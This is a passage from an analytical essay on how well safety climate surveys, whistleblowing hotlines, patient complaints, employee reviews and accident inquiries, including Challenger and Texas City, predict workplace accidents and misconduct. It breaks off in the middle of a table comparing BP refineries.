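Bergman and colleagues concluded that a survey can forecast minor incidents for at least two years but more serious ones for only three months, and they recommended surveying staff at least quarterly. They suggested that managers may respond to serious incidents by changing the site, which would make the old answers out of date. If so, the shorter forecast period for serious incidents would partly be a sign that managers were acting on them.

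The three-month figure needs considerable caution. With only 42 sites, the researchers did not rely on significance tests. They instead treated anything above 1% as worth interpreting, and acknowledge that they may have overinterpreted small fluctuations. Their table of averages implies about 200 of the more serious incidents in the year after the survey, or about 17 a month across the whole company, so the 10.8% for the first month may reflect events at a handful of sites. Climate also did not predict near misses over any period, which is odd if near misses and accidents have the same causes, although employees had more freedom over whether and how to report a near miss.

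The company's incident records may have been a better forecast than the survey. Across the 42 sites, the number of more serious incidents in the year before the survey correlated at 0.71 with the number in the year after, and for minor incidents the correlation was 0.90. The climate score correlated at 0.08 with later serious incidents and −0.21 with later minor ones, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero in a group this small. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the records, because the figures look like raw counts, and a large site will have more incidents than a small one every year. Even so, anyone who proposes climate as a leading indicator ought to show that it improves on last year's incident count. Bergman and colleagues did not include past incidents when they tested the survey as a forecast.

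### Individual workers

Danish researchers made a better attempt to account for earlier accidents. *Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents? (2018)* followed 3,864 blue-collar workers who answered a national survey in both 2012 and 2014. In 2012, the workers answered five questions about safety climate, and the researchers counted the problems each person reported. In 2014, the workers said whether an accident in the past 12 months had led to more than one day of sickness absence.

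Compared with workers who had reported no problems, those who had reported two had 1.84 times the odds of an accident (plausible range 1.22 to 2.77), and those who had reported three or more had 2.22 times the odds (1.60 to 3.09). Accidents became more likely as the number of problems rose, even after the researchers adjusted for age, occupation, lifestyle and any accident reported in 2012, so reverse causation cannot easily explain the whole result.

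The 84% and 122% figures are increases in odds, which exaggerate the difference in risk. Ajslev, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2017), in *Safety climate and accidents at work*, found that 5.7% of about 15,000 Danish workers had had an accident that led to sickness absence in the past year. If that were the rate among workers who reported no problems, the odds would translate into accident rates of about 10%, which is 76% higher, and about 12% for the workers with the most climate problems, which is 108% higher.

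The accidents in this study happened between one and two years after the first survey, well beyond the three months in Bergman and colleagues' study. The two findings are compatible because the Danish researchers followed people rather than sites, and someone with a careless employer in 2012 may well have had the same employer, or done the same sort of job, in 2014.

But the same people reported both the safety climate and the accidents. Workers who tend to notice shortcomings, or to play them down, may do the same with accidents. Adjusting for accidents reported in 2012 removes some of this bias, because a habit of over-reporting would have affected those reports too. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three earlier meta-analyses whose results are consistent with this bias. Survey scores had correlations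 of between −0.22 and −0.39 with accidents and injuries, but of between 0.43 and 0.61 with how safely employees said they behaved. Climate may be more closely related to behaviour than to accidents, but part of the difference could come from asking the same people about both climate and behaviour.

Using an outside record of the outcome avoids this problem. *Safety climate at work and risk of long term sickness absence* describes a study in which researchers looked up 63,500 Danish employees in a national register of welfare payments. Long absences have many causes besides accidents, however, so the outcome was independently recorded but less relevant.

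### Hospital wards

*Can staff and patient perspectives on hospital safety predict harm-free care?* (Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues, 2015) compared survey answers from 648 staff and 822 patients on 33 wards in Yorkshire and the Humber with each ward's score for harm-free care. On one day each month, staff on English wards recorded which patients had a pressure ulcer, a fall, a urinary infection with a catheter or a new blood clot. The score was the share of patients with none of these.

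The overall safety grade that staff gave their ward correlated with harm-free care at 0.54, far more strongly than the figures from industry. The correlation for patients' safety ratings was slightly stronger, at 0.58. The two ratings overlapped only a little, which suggests that patients notice things that staff do not. A model that combined both ratings with ward size, ward type and patient age accounted for 49% of the variation between wards.

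The paper's title uses the word "predict", but the harm scores came from the same months as the surveys. Some wards display their harm scores on the wall, and Lawton and colleagues accept that staff may have had recent scores in mind when they answered. They think this is unlikely for patients, who have nothing to compare the scores with, but a patient who has just had a fall may rate the ward lower because of it. The study is good evidence that staff know how safe their ward is at present. It didn't test how long that knowledge remains useful, or cover errors such as wrong diagnoses, which the harm score leaves out.

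### From injuries to disasters

Almost all of this evidence concerns events that happen often enough to analyse. The chemical company had a category for deaths, permanent disabilities and damage above $150,000, but both teams had to drop it because there were too few cases, so even the research designed around process safety could not test whether climate predicts the most serious events. Beus and colleagues compared studies of more severe injuries with studies that included minor ones. The correlation with later injuries was −0.08 in the first group and −0.26 in the second, but the first figure came from only two samples and the difference could easily be due to chance. Texas City showed that a measure that predicts injuries does not necessarily predict explosions.

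Morrow and colleagues faced the same difficulty in nuclear power, where accidents are extremely rare. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. They surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97% of the nuclear plants in the United States, and received 2,876 responses. Instead of accidents, they looked at a wide range of less serious problems, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, lost power production, human errors, injuries, chemical impurities and inspection findings. They compared the survey results with these measures at the time of the survey and a year later, and reported statistically significant correlations with several.

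This was an unusually complete group of organisations, which included plants with both good and bad records. However, some of the outcomes are not really independent of the survey. One was the number of allegations, which are safety concerns that staff and members of the public bring to the NRC. Another was how often inspectors linked a fault to a wider theme, such as the plant's willingness to hear concerns. A link between poor survey scores and more allegations would show that two measures of employee concern agree, which supports the survey as a measure of concern but does not show that it predicts failures. Shutdowns, errors and lost production are better tests, though they do not show whether the survey predicts reactor accidents.

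Morrow and colleagues point out that earlier studies following organisations over time had mixed results. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations found correlations in the expected direction, but none was significant. Neal and Griffin followed work groups over five years and found that safe behaviour predicted the next year's accidents but safety climate did not. Zohar had more success predicting minor injuries over five months in one manufacturing firm, which is consistent with the idea that surveys lose their predictive value quickly.

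### Answers under fear

Fear can distort surveys as well as hotline reports. Employees who expect punishment may choose "agree" throughout or not reply at all. Bergman and colleagues report that 58% of the staff invited at the chemical company replied. The invitation came from the global director responsible for safety and health, and each week the company told site leaders how many of their staff had replied, partly to create some competition. This probably raised the response rate, but nervous employees might have wondered who would see their answers. Lawton and colleagues instead used paper questionnaires coded by ward but not by person, which staff returned in drop boxes.

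Some employees are evidently willing to admit in surveys that they fear reprisals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) cites surveys in which an "unacceptably high percentage" of the NRC's own staff did so, although the organisation campaigns on nuclear safety and the description is its own. A direct question about reprisals may therefore be more useful than another question about protective equipment.

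Fear also affects the accident records that researchers use to test surveys. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries unreported, for reasons that include fear of discipline and the loss of bonuses. Safety climate probably affects how many injuries employees report. *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* argues that employees talk more openly about safety where the climate is good, and the same may be true of their own injuries. Suppose a well-run site has 20 injuries and staff report 18, while a badly run site has 40 and staff report 16. The badly run site will appear to have fewer injuries, so if employees at both sites answer the survey honestly, a researcher will underestimate how well it predicts injuries. If staff at the badly run site are afraid to answer honestly,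 the site will have a good survey score, and its short injury list will seem to confirm that score.

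## Hotline reports, complaints and staff reviews as predictors

Hotline calls and written complaints usually describe something specific that somebody thought worth reporting, whereas few answers in a safety climate survey identify a hazard. Companies and hospitals collect these reports all year round, so researchers can compare hundreds of organisations, including those where nothing went wrong. But, as with Firms A and B, the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report as well as on the level of danger.

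### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. The reports concerned accounting, harassment, business integrity, workplace safety, and the theft or misuse of company property. Human resources reports were the largest group, according to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, which draws on an interview with Welch. The study is therefore about how companies deal with employees' concerns in general, including but not limited to hazards.

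The researchers measured how actively a company used its hotline by the number of reports, the amount of information in each, and how often managers reviewed them. They then looked at government fines and at "material" lawsuits, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits.

The abstract of the 2020 paper does not include the size of the difference. The figures usually quoted come from an earlier version covering just over 900 companies, which the researchers summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The final estimates may differ. Each figure in the table is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use. If use follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average uses its hotline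 more than about 84% of companies do.

| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

If the average company had ten lawsuits pending, a company with this much more hotline activity would have about 9.3, based on the three-year figure. That difference could be worth a lot of money across a thousand companies, but a regulator could not use it to identify a dangerous company.

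Stubben and Welch (2018) interpreted their findings in the *Harvard Business Review*, arguing that every large organisation has many problems and that the number of reports mostly reflects how many of them managers hear about. Managers who hear early can act before anybody sues. Stubben and Welch met compliance officers whose executives aimed for zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

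Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, and they found no link between internal reports and complaints to regulators. This is their main evidence that internal reports don't simply track problems, because if they did, companies with more reports would face more of both. They also cite research by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, who found that external whistleblowing, by contrast, was associated with more lawsuits later and with poor performance. An employee who goes to a regulator has often given up on the company, so external reports may be a sign that it handled earlier concerns badly.

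### Good management or good information?

Companies with busy hotlines were older and more profitable than the others, and had fewer employees. Hotline use was lower at companies that were growing fast, showed signs of manipulating their earnings, or had rules protecting managers from shareholders. A well-run company may encourage reports and also treat its staff and customers properly, in which case it would have had fewer lawsuits even without the hotline. Statistical controls can allow for a company's age or profits, but much of what makes a company well run is not recorded in any database.

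This objection matters more to a board than to a regulator. If the reports prevented nothing, a regulator could still treat a busy hotline as a good sign when forecasting, but a board that advertised its hotline to reduce lawsuits would be disappointed.

Hotline use was not linked to external complaints, which also weakens the researchers' explanation that managers were fixing problems that would otherwise have reached a regulator. If they were, companies with busy hotlines should have had fewer external complaints. Such complaints may be too rare for a difference to show up, but the result is still better evidence that a busy hotline isn't a sign of trouble than that it prevents trouble.

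The source of the data also calls for some caution. The reports came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and has reproduced the *Harvard Business Review* article on its website. The company benefits from the findings, though that is not evidence that it influenced them. The data are proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the analysis. The sample consists of NAVEX's customers, which include more than half of the Fortune 500 according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, so the study cannot compare companies with and without hotlines.

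Stubben and Welch also did not see the text of the reports. They knew whether a report concerned workplace safety or harassment and how much information it contained, but not whether a safety report described a blocked fire exit or a missing sign.

### The same test in hospitals

Researchers can run a similar test in English hospitals, using an outcome closer to safety. Since 2003, staff in the National Health Service (NHS) have reported patient safety incidents, meaning events that harmed a patient or could have, to a national database. Staff classed about 70% of the reported incidents as causing no harm. The database therefore mixes safety failures with near misses, but any report can serve as a warning about what might happen next.

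Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, calculated the number of incident reports per 100 admissions in 2011 for each NHS hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals). This rate had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the trusts' mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected given the patients' age and illnesses. Its correlation with patients' ratings of their care was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

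Soon after the database started, Hutchinson and colleagues had also found no link, which they attributed to low reporting. That explanation was weaker by 2013, when staff were filing over a million reports a year. But the database may still have held only a small share of what went wrong. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison with patients' case notes, in which the system had picked up about 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

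Because staff report so few incidents, a small difference in the share they report has a large effect on the count. A hospital whose staff report 10% of incidents will have twice as many reports as one with the same number of incidents whose staff report 5%. Dividing by admissions adjusts for hospital size, but not for differences in the share of incidents reported.

A staff survey suggests that willingness to report varies in this way. Trusts had higher reporting rates where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them about changes made as a result (0.20). Rates were lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month had no significant correlation with the reporting rate (0.09). All these correlations are weak, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would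 be expected if the rate depended more on willingness to report than on the number of incidents.

The detailed results of the same paper do not support the statement in its abstract that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer litigation claims, which would have matched the finding about American companies. The correlation between reports and claims per bed was −0.15, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in eight. The link was still not significant after Howell and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the hospitals. Hospitals with more reports of actual harm had more claims, perhaps because staff document an incident more carefully when they expect the patient to sue.

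Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, although regulators were then doing so. The American result does not necessarily conflict with theirs. A well-run organisation probably has fewer problems, which lowers the number of reports, but hears about a larger share of them, which raises it. These effects could cancel out in some industries but not others.

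### Reading what people wrote

Counting complaints gives a lost urine sample the same weight as a missed cancer. Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, tested whether the content of complaints is more informative than their number. The complaints came from patients and their families, so they are not internal warnings in the strict sense. But hospitals receive and keep them, and could act on them as they would on a warning from staff.

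The researchers used freedom of information requests to obtain 2,017 anonymised complaints, about 2.5 million words, from 59 NHS trusts. Two psychology graduates identified each problem in each letter and graded the clinical ones from 1 to 3 for severity. Mistaking a fractured wrist for muscle damage and diagnosing it correctly a week later counted as low severity. Mistaking a kidney tumour for a cyst, in a patient who then donated the other kidney, counted as high severity. Non-clinical problems such as car parking scored 0. Each trust's score was the average severity of all the problems in its complaints.

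The researchers then compared four measures taken from patients with the same kind of mortality ratio that Howell and colleagues used.

| Measure from patients | Correlation with mortality |
|---|---|
| Survey of patients' experience | −0.01 |
| Complaints per 1,000 admissions | 0.08 |
| Average tone of the words in complaints | −0.12 |
| Average severity of the problems | 0.27 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence on its own, because when someone tests four measures that have no real link with an outcome, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold. Severity had a clearer link with mortality (p < 0.01) in a second analysis that also adjusted for trust size, staff surveys and staff incident reports. An increase of one standard deviation in severity was associated with about four more deaths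 for every 100 expected. The staff survey of care standards also had a significant link with mortality, but the number of incidents that staff reported did not, even when the researchers counted only the severe ones.

The complaints came from two points in 2013 and the mortality figures from around the same time, so the study does not show that complaints forecast deaths. Deaths may even lead to complaints, because a hospital with more avoidable deaths has more bereaved relatives, whose letters are likely to describe grave errors. Complaints do seem to contain information about safety that staff reports lack, and Reader and Gillespie suggest two reasons. Patients notice lapses that clinicians tend not to report, such as ignored alarms and mistakes in notes, and they have no employer to fear. Many patients also write only as a last resort, so a large number of serious complaints may mean that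 staff did not deal with the problems when patients first raised them.

Grading 2,017 letters by hand is slow, so Gillespie and Reader later tried software on comments that patients had posted online. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (2022), the software was good at spotting safety incidents, and its results were associated with hospital mortality and independent of the number of incidents that staff reported. It probably did better than the earlier measure of tone because it looked for incidents, whereas a letter's tone may not match the seriousness of its subject.

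*Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) tested whether anonymous employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, could predict corporate violations. The reviews covered more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. Campbell and Shang first identified words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law than in reviews of similar companies that did not. They then combined the counts of those words into a score for each company and year, and checked whether the score predicted violations in data they had not used to build it.

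The score still predicted misconduct after allowing for company size, performance, press coverage, industry risk and earlier violations. Safety climate research mostly lacks this comparison with earlier violations. The score was most useful for companies with little history of misconduct, which a regulator working from past offences would overlook. It also rose before whistleblower complaints did.

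The two studies measured different things, which may explain why more employee criticism was a bad sign here but a good sign in the hotline study. Stubben and Welch counted reports to management, whereas Campbell and Shang scored the wording of employees' public reviews. A company with many hotline reports and few bitter reviews would do well on both measures.

The score gives an inspector little indication of what to look for, which is a serious weakness in a warning system. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group whose Violation Tracker database the study used, quotes some of the score's words from a newspaper account of the research, including "harass" and "hostile" but also "bureaucracy", "meritocracy" and "strict". Because a complaint about bureaucracy doesn't identify a crime, the study supports the frequency claim more than the naming claim. The study also counts only violations that an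 authority detected, so the score might partly predict which companies regulators watch closely. If regulators started to rely on the score, companies would have a reason to encourage friendlier reviews.

### One indicator among 150

In 2013 the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a tool that tried to combine about 150 indicators for each hospital trust into one score. The indicators included death rates, waiting times, surveys and reports from whistle-blowers. The CQC aimed to find the trusts most likely to provide poor care and inspect them first. An earlier tool had used hundreds of weighted indicators along with comments that staff coded by hand, but *Wisdom of patients* notes that it was heavily criticised for its complexity and for the quality and timeliness of its information.

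The new tool was much simpler. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and a trust's overall score was:

risk score = sum of the indicator scores / (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

Alerts from whistle-blowers thus entered the score, but with no more weight than any other indicator, such as staff uptake of the flu vaccine. The worst possible result on whistle-blowing added 2 to the numerator of a trust's score, against a denominator of about 300, which raised the score by about 0.7 percentage points. The CQC sorted trusts into six bands, each at least one percentage point wide, so this could move many trusts into the next higher-risk band, but never further.

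*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the ratings that teams of inspectors gave an average of 77 days later, in 103 inspections of 90 trusts. In the table, "poor" combines the two lower ratings, "requires improvement" and "inadequate".

| | Rated poor | Rated good or outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 39 | 11 | 50 |
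| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 82 | 21 | 103 |

In the high-risk group, 39 in 50 (78%) got a poor rating, compared with 81% of the low-risk group and 80% overall. The tool classified 47.6% of the inspections correctly, whereas predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right about 80% of the time.

The CQC's risk tool may have done a little better at identifying the worst trusts. Thirteen inspections led to an "inadequate" rating, and six of those trusts had been in the highest risk band. Griffiths and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.8% for this test, which implies that 27 inspections involved a trust in that band. About 22% of the highest band were therefore rated inadequate, compared with 9% of the rest. With only 13 such ratings, the gap could be due to chance, and the researchers found no significant link between the risk score and the lowest rating.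 They concluded that the CQC could not use the tool to decide where to inspect first.

The hypotheses all concerned the total score, so the result does not show that whistle-blower alerts are useless. An informative item could have been masked by the 149 others. A rating is also an inspector's judgement, based partly on whether the service is caring and responsive, and not a safety failure. A fair test would examine the alerts separately, grade them for severity as Reader and Gillespie graded complaints, and compare them with harm to patients in the following year.

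### Who files a report

The same number of reports can indicate different levels of risk depending on who filed them. In the NHS database, doctors had about three times the odds of other staff of reporting a death, and reports from pharmacies were the most likely to describe an event that caused no harm. A trust that persuaded its pharmacists to report more would record many more harmless medication errors without becoming more dangerous. Analysts could correct for this if they knew which type of staff filed each report, but only 16% of the reports included that information.

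Employees also differ in what they know. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* describes a study in which employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct, a small drop, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The drop was concentrated among older employees, those working in the same state as the head office and those more likely to be managers, who the researchers think had more private information about the misconduct. Averaging ratings across the whole workforce would dilute the opinions of the few who knew, so a regulator might learn more from a few well-placed employees than from many reviews.

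Welch writes in Security Magazine that second-hand hotline reports turned out to be more valuable and credible than people used to think. A witness who is afraid to report may tell a colleague who is willing to do so.

The design of a reporting channel also affects which concerns it captures. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that staff often considered formal channels cumbersome and unreliable. Staff sometimes had to turn a complicated worry into a legally verifiable document before they could submit it. Such a rule would exclude many early warnings, because people often notice that something is wrong before they can prove it.

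### What managers did with the report

Most of the records here count reports without distinguishing those that managers acted on from those they ignored. Stubben and Welch came closest, because they knew how often managers had reviewed reports, how long the reviews took and what came of them. But their measures of hotline use included the frequency of review, so a company could look active because its employees reported a lot or because its managers reviewed reports often. This makes it hard to say whether their result supports the frequency claim or the handling claim. Frequent review is also weak evidence of good handling, since a manager can review a complaint repeatedly without acting on it.

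Their data could support a better test. Among companies with similar numbers of reports per employee, researchers could compare those that investigated quickly and confirmed or dismissed each concern with those that left cases open. If the handling claim is correct, the second group should have more lawsuits and fines later.

Reporting channels that lead to no action may do harm. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn that a system may even make misconduct worse if a company does not punish the wrongdoing it uncovers. In the NHS survey, trusts where staff heard about changes made after incidents had more reports, which fits the theory that employees stop reporting when nothing happens. Järvinen and colleagues found that healthcare managers commonly disregarded whistleblowers' concerns, but there is little evidence on the results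 of whistleblowing in healthcare. Ten of their 14 studies were purely qualitative, and the other four had between 58 and 479 participants each, too few to test whether hospitals that respond well to staff concerns have fewer deaths.

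## Warnings found by accident inquiries

Most records of reports and complaints contain little about what managers did next. Accident inquiries contain much more, because investigators can question witnesses, read private memos and trace a warning from the engineer who wrote it to the manager who set it aside. But inquiries are held after accidents, so their cases are selected on the outcome. They are therefore most useful as evidence of how organisations handle warnings, though a few also contain part of the comparison needed to test whether the warnings predicted later failures.

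### Eight years of memos about the O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each of the shuttle's boosters in segments. At every joint between segments, a primary O-ring had to hold back the burning gas, with a secondary ring behind it in case it failed. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the doubts about this design to a 1977 pressure test, in which the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other instead of closing up.

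On 9 January 1978, John Miller sent a memo about the joint to his superior, Glenn Eudy, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The memo called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Miller sent a second memo a year later. The commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

The best-known memo came from Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, who on 31 July 1985 wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. That April, hot gas had burned past the primary ring in a joint near a booster's nozzle and damaged the secondary ring. Boisjoly warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order-loss of human life". Four colleagues received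 copies, according to the Online Ethics Center, which reproduces the memo.

Thiokol responded to the memo. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly quotes his notebook, which records that an attempt to form a team to work on the seals had virtually failed on 19 July, and that the memo "finally got some response". The team first met on 15 August. Four days later, a briefing at NASA headquarters described the lack of a good secondary seal in these joints as "most critical" and recommended action as soon as possible. It also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if technicians checked every joint for leaks at a high enough pressure. The shuttle flew five more times before Challenger and its crew were lost.

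### The call on the eve of the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site could fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. They had a few hours to prepare charts for a conference call with NASA. Lund presented their advice not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. He was said to have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and he later told the Rogers Commission that he may have used some of those words. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported NASA's explanation that the engineers' data "didn't hold together".

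Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol returned to the call with a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody on the call spoke, and Challenger took off about twelve hours later.

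Lund told the commission that the burden of proof had moved. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that the boosters were ready. That evening, Lund felt that he had to prove they were not ready, and he couldn't. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he could only say that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Few engineers could have met this standard, because proving that a joint will fail usually requires a joint that has already failed.

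The warning also became weaker as it moved up the organisation. Soon after the call, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, and did not mention the O-rings. He considered the O-rings a matter for his own level of management, and one that Thiokol and Marshall had settled. At about five in the morning, Mulloy and his manager told the director of Marshall that Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and had resolved it. The director testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers opposed the launch. NASA's safety staff could not have passed on the warning because nobody had invited them to the call, which surprised the Rogers Commission.

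### Two readings of the same files

The commission concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It thought it highly unlikely that the officials with final authority would have launched if they had known all the facts. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". On this reading, the engineers knew of the danger, but the organisation stopped their warnings from getting through.

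The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the engineers and managers who worked on the joint had come to accept the damage through a series of official decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time. She rejected the image, made familiar by the Ford Pinto memo, of managers who knowingly trade lives for a schedule. She called the gradual acceptance of such damage the normalisation of deviance. When a part behaves unexpectedly, the group responsible reviews the evidence, decides that the risk is acceptable and flies again. If the flight succeeds, the unexpected behaviour becomes part of the normal range, and the next, slightly worse instance is compared with that wider range instead of the original design.

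The commission's own record of the flights fits this description well.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How the programme responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage to two primary rings | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
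| January 1985 | Soot had passed two primary rings between segments, and heat had reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

The calculated maximum of 0.090 inches was meant to provide a safety margin, and the fourth flight exceeded it by almost 90%. Mulloy told the commission that the calculation assumed the primary ring had sealed, which it had not on this flight. The programme blamed the leak check, which it had run at too low a pressure to detect a faulty seal, and raised the pressure. Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that the result should also have cast doubt on the calculations for the other joints.

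Boisjoly's memo also gives Vaughan some support. In it, he described the "mistakenly accepted position" as flying without fear of failure while running tests that would eventually lead to a solution, and wrote that the damage from April had changed that position. His chart for the eve of the launch gave the rationale for continuing to fly, and he testified that he had been comfortable with it under normal conditions. The engineers who protested that night were therefore objecting to launching in the cold, and had not been demanding that NASA ground the shuttle.

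Vaughan's account fits the early years less well. The Marshall memos of 1978 and 1979 called the design unacceptable, and NASA did not act on them, which is closer to the commission's account. Less than a week before a launch in April 1983, NASA also approved the waiver that allowed the shuttle to fly without a dependable secondary ring. Two officials said it did so to let the flight go ahead, although the manager who signed the waiver denied this. Pressure to launch and gradual acceptance probably reinforced each other.

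The two readings lead to different measures of danger. If managers blocked the message, a regulator should look for warnings that stopped halfway up the organisation. If the group had redefined the danger, then even with a clear channel to the top, senior officials would have heard that the condition was undesirable but acceptable, and they might well have agreed. Counting memos would miss this. Counting how often an organisation relaxes a limit after breaking it might be more useful, since waivers leave a record and the count could begin long before any accident.

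Nobody knows how well such a count would predict failures. Vaughan considered the process an ordinary feature of organisations, which implies that it also occurs in many that never have a disaster. Engineers constantly conclude that a design tolerates more than they first assumed, and they are often right. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after managers had come to accept insulating foam striking the craft during launches. This looks like the same process, but 87 missions had returned safely between the two losses, and the programme must have accepted many other anomalies on those flights.

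### The flights missing from the argument

Challenger is unusual because the files contain figures for flights that went well. The engineers pointed to a January 1985 flight on which a lot of soot had passed the primary rings, with the joints at 53°F. Someone on the call replied that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. With only those two flights to compare, temperature looked like a poor explanation for the soot.

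The comparison left out the flights with no damage. The Rogers Commission later plotted the temperatures of the damaged flights alone, and then of all flights. The counts below come from its table of flights. They cover damage to the joints between booster segments and exclude one early mission whose boosters sank.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
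| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The four coldest flights all had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged flights would be about 1 in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm can be chosen after seeing which flights had damage. The programme had also raised the pressure of its leak checks early in 1984, which the commission linked to more damage. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage and only 2 of the 11 warm ones did, so the pressure cannot explain the whole pattern.

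Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's view that a chart of every flight might have led to a different decision. The engineers weakened a warning that turned out to be right by making the same mistake as an inquiry that studies only failures. They also had evidence from bench tests earlier in 1985, in which Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring and then released it. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The engineers wanted to wait because no flight had been as cold as the coming one, though a sceptic could reasonably object to their warning on the same grounds.

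### Texas City and four other refineries

At BP's Texas City refinery, the warning came from the workforce as a whole. Management had hired consultants, the Telos Group, to study the refinery's safety culture, and they delivered their findings in January 2005. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that injured workers in the survey often felt BP blamed them instead of looking for deeper causes. The consultants also wrote that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day. On 23 March, an explosion at the refinery killed 15 workers.

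The survey gave a very clear warning about the refinery, but it did not point to the danger that caused the explosion, which happened when operators overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. The two months between the survey and the explosion also left little time to change the habits of a large refinery, so they are weaker evidence of neglect than NASA's eight years.

The Texas City inquiries include a comparison with similar sites, which most inquiries lack. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) was the official investigation of the explosion. The board also asked BP to set up an independent panel, led by the former Secretary of State James Baker, to review all five of its American refineries. The panel used interviews, visits, a workforce survey and a review of documents (Rodriguez et al., 2011).

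The panel judged that BP had not established a "positive, trusting, and open environment" at three of the five refineries, Texas City, Toledo in Ohio and Whiting in Indiana, The Independent reported. The other two were Carson in California and Cherry Point in Washington State. The panel's technical consultants found serious lapses in equipment and procedures at all five, though some plants were better than others, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

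| | Texas City | The other four refineries |
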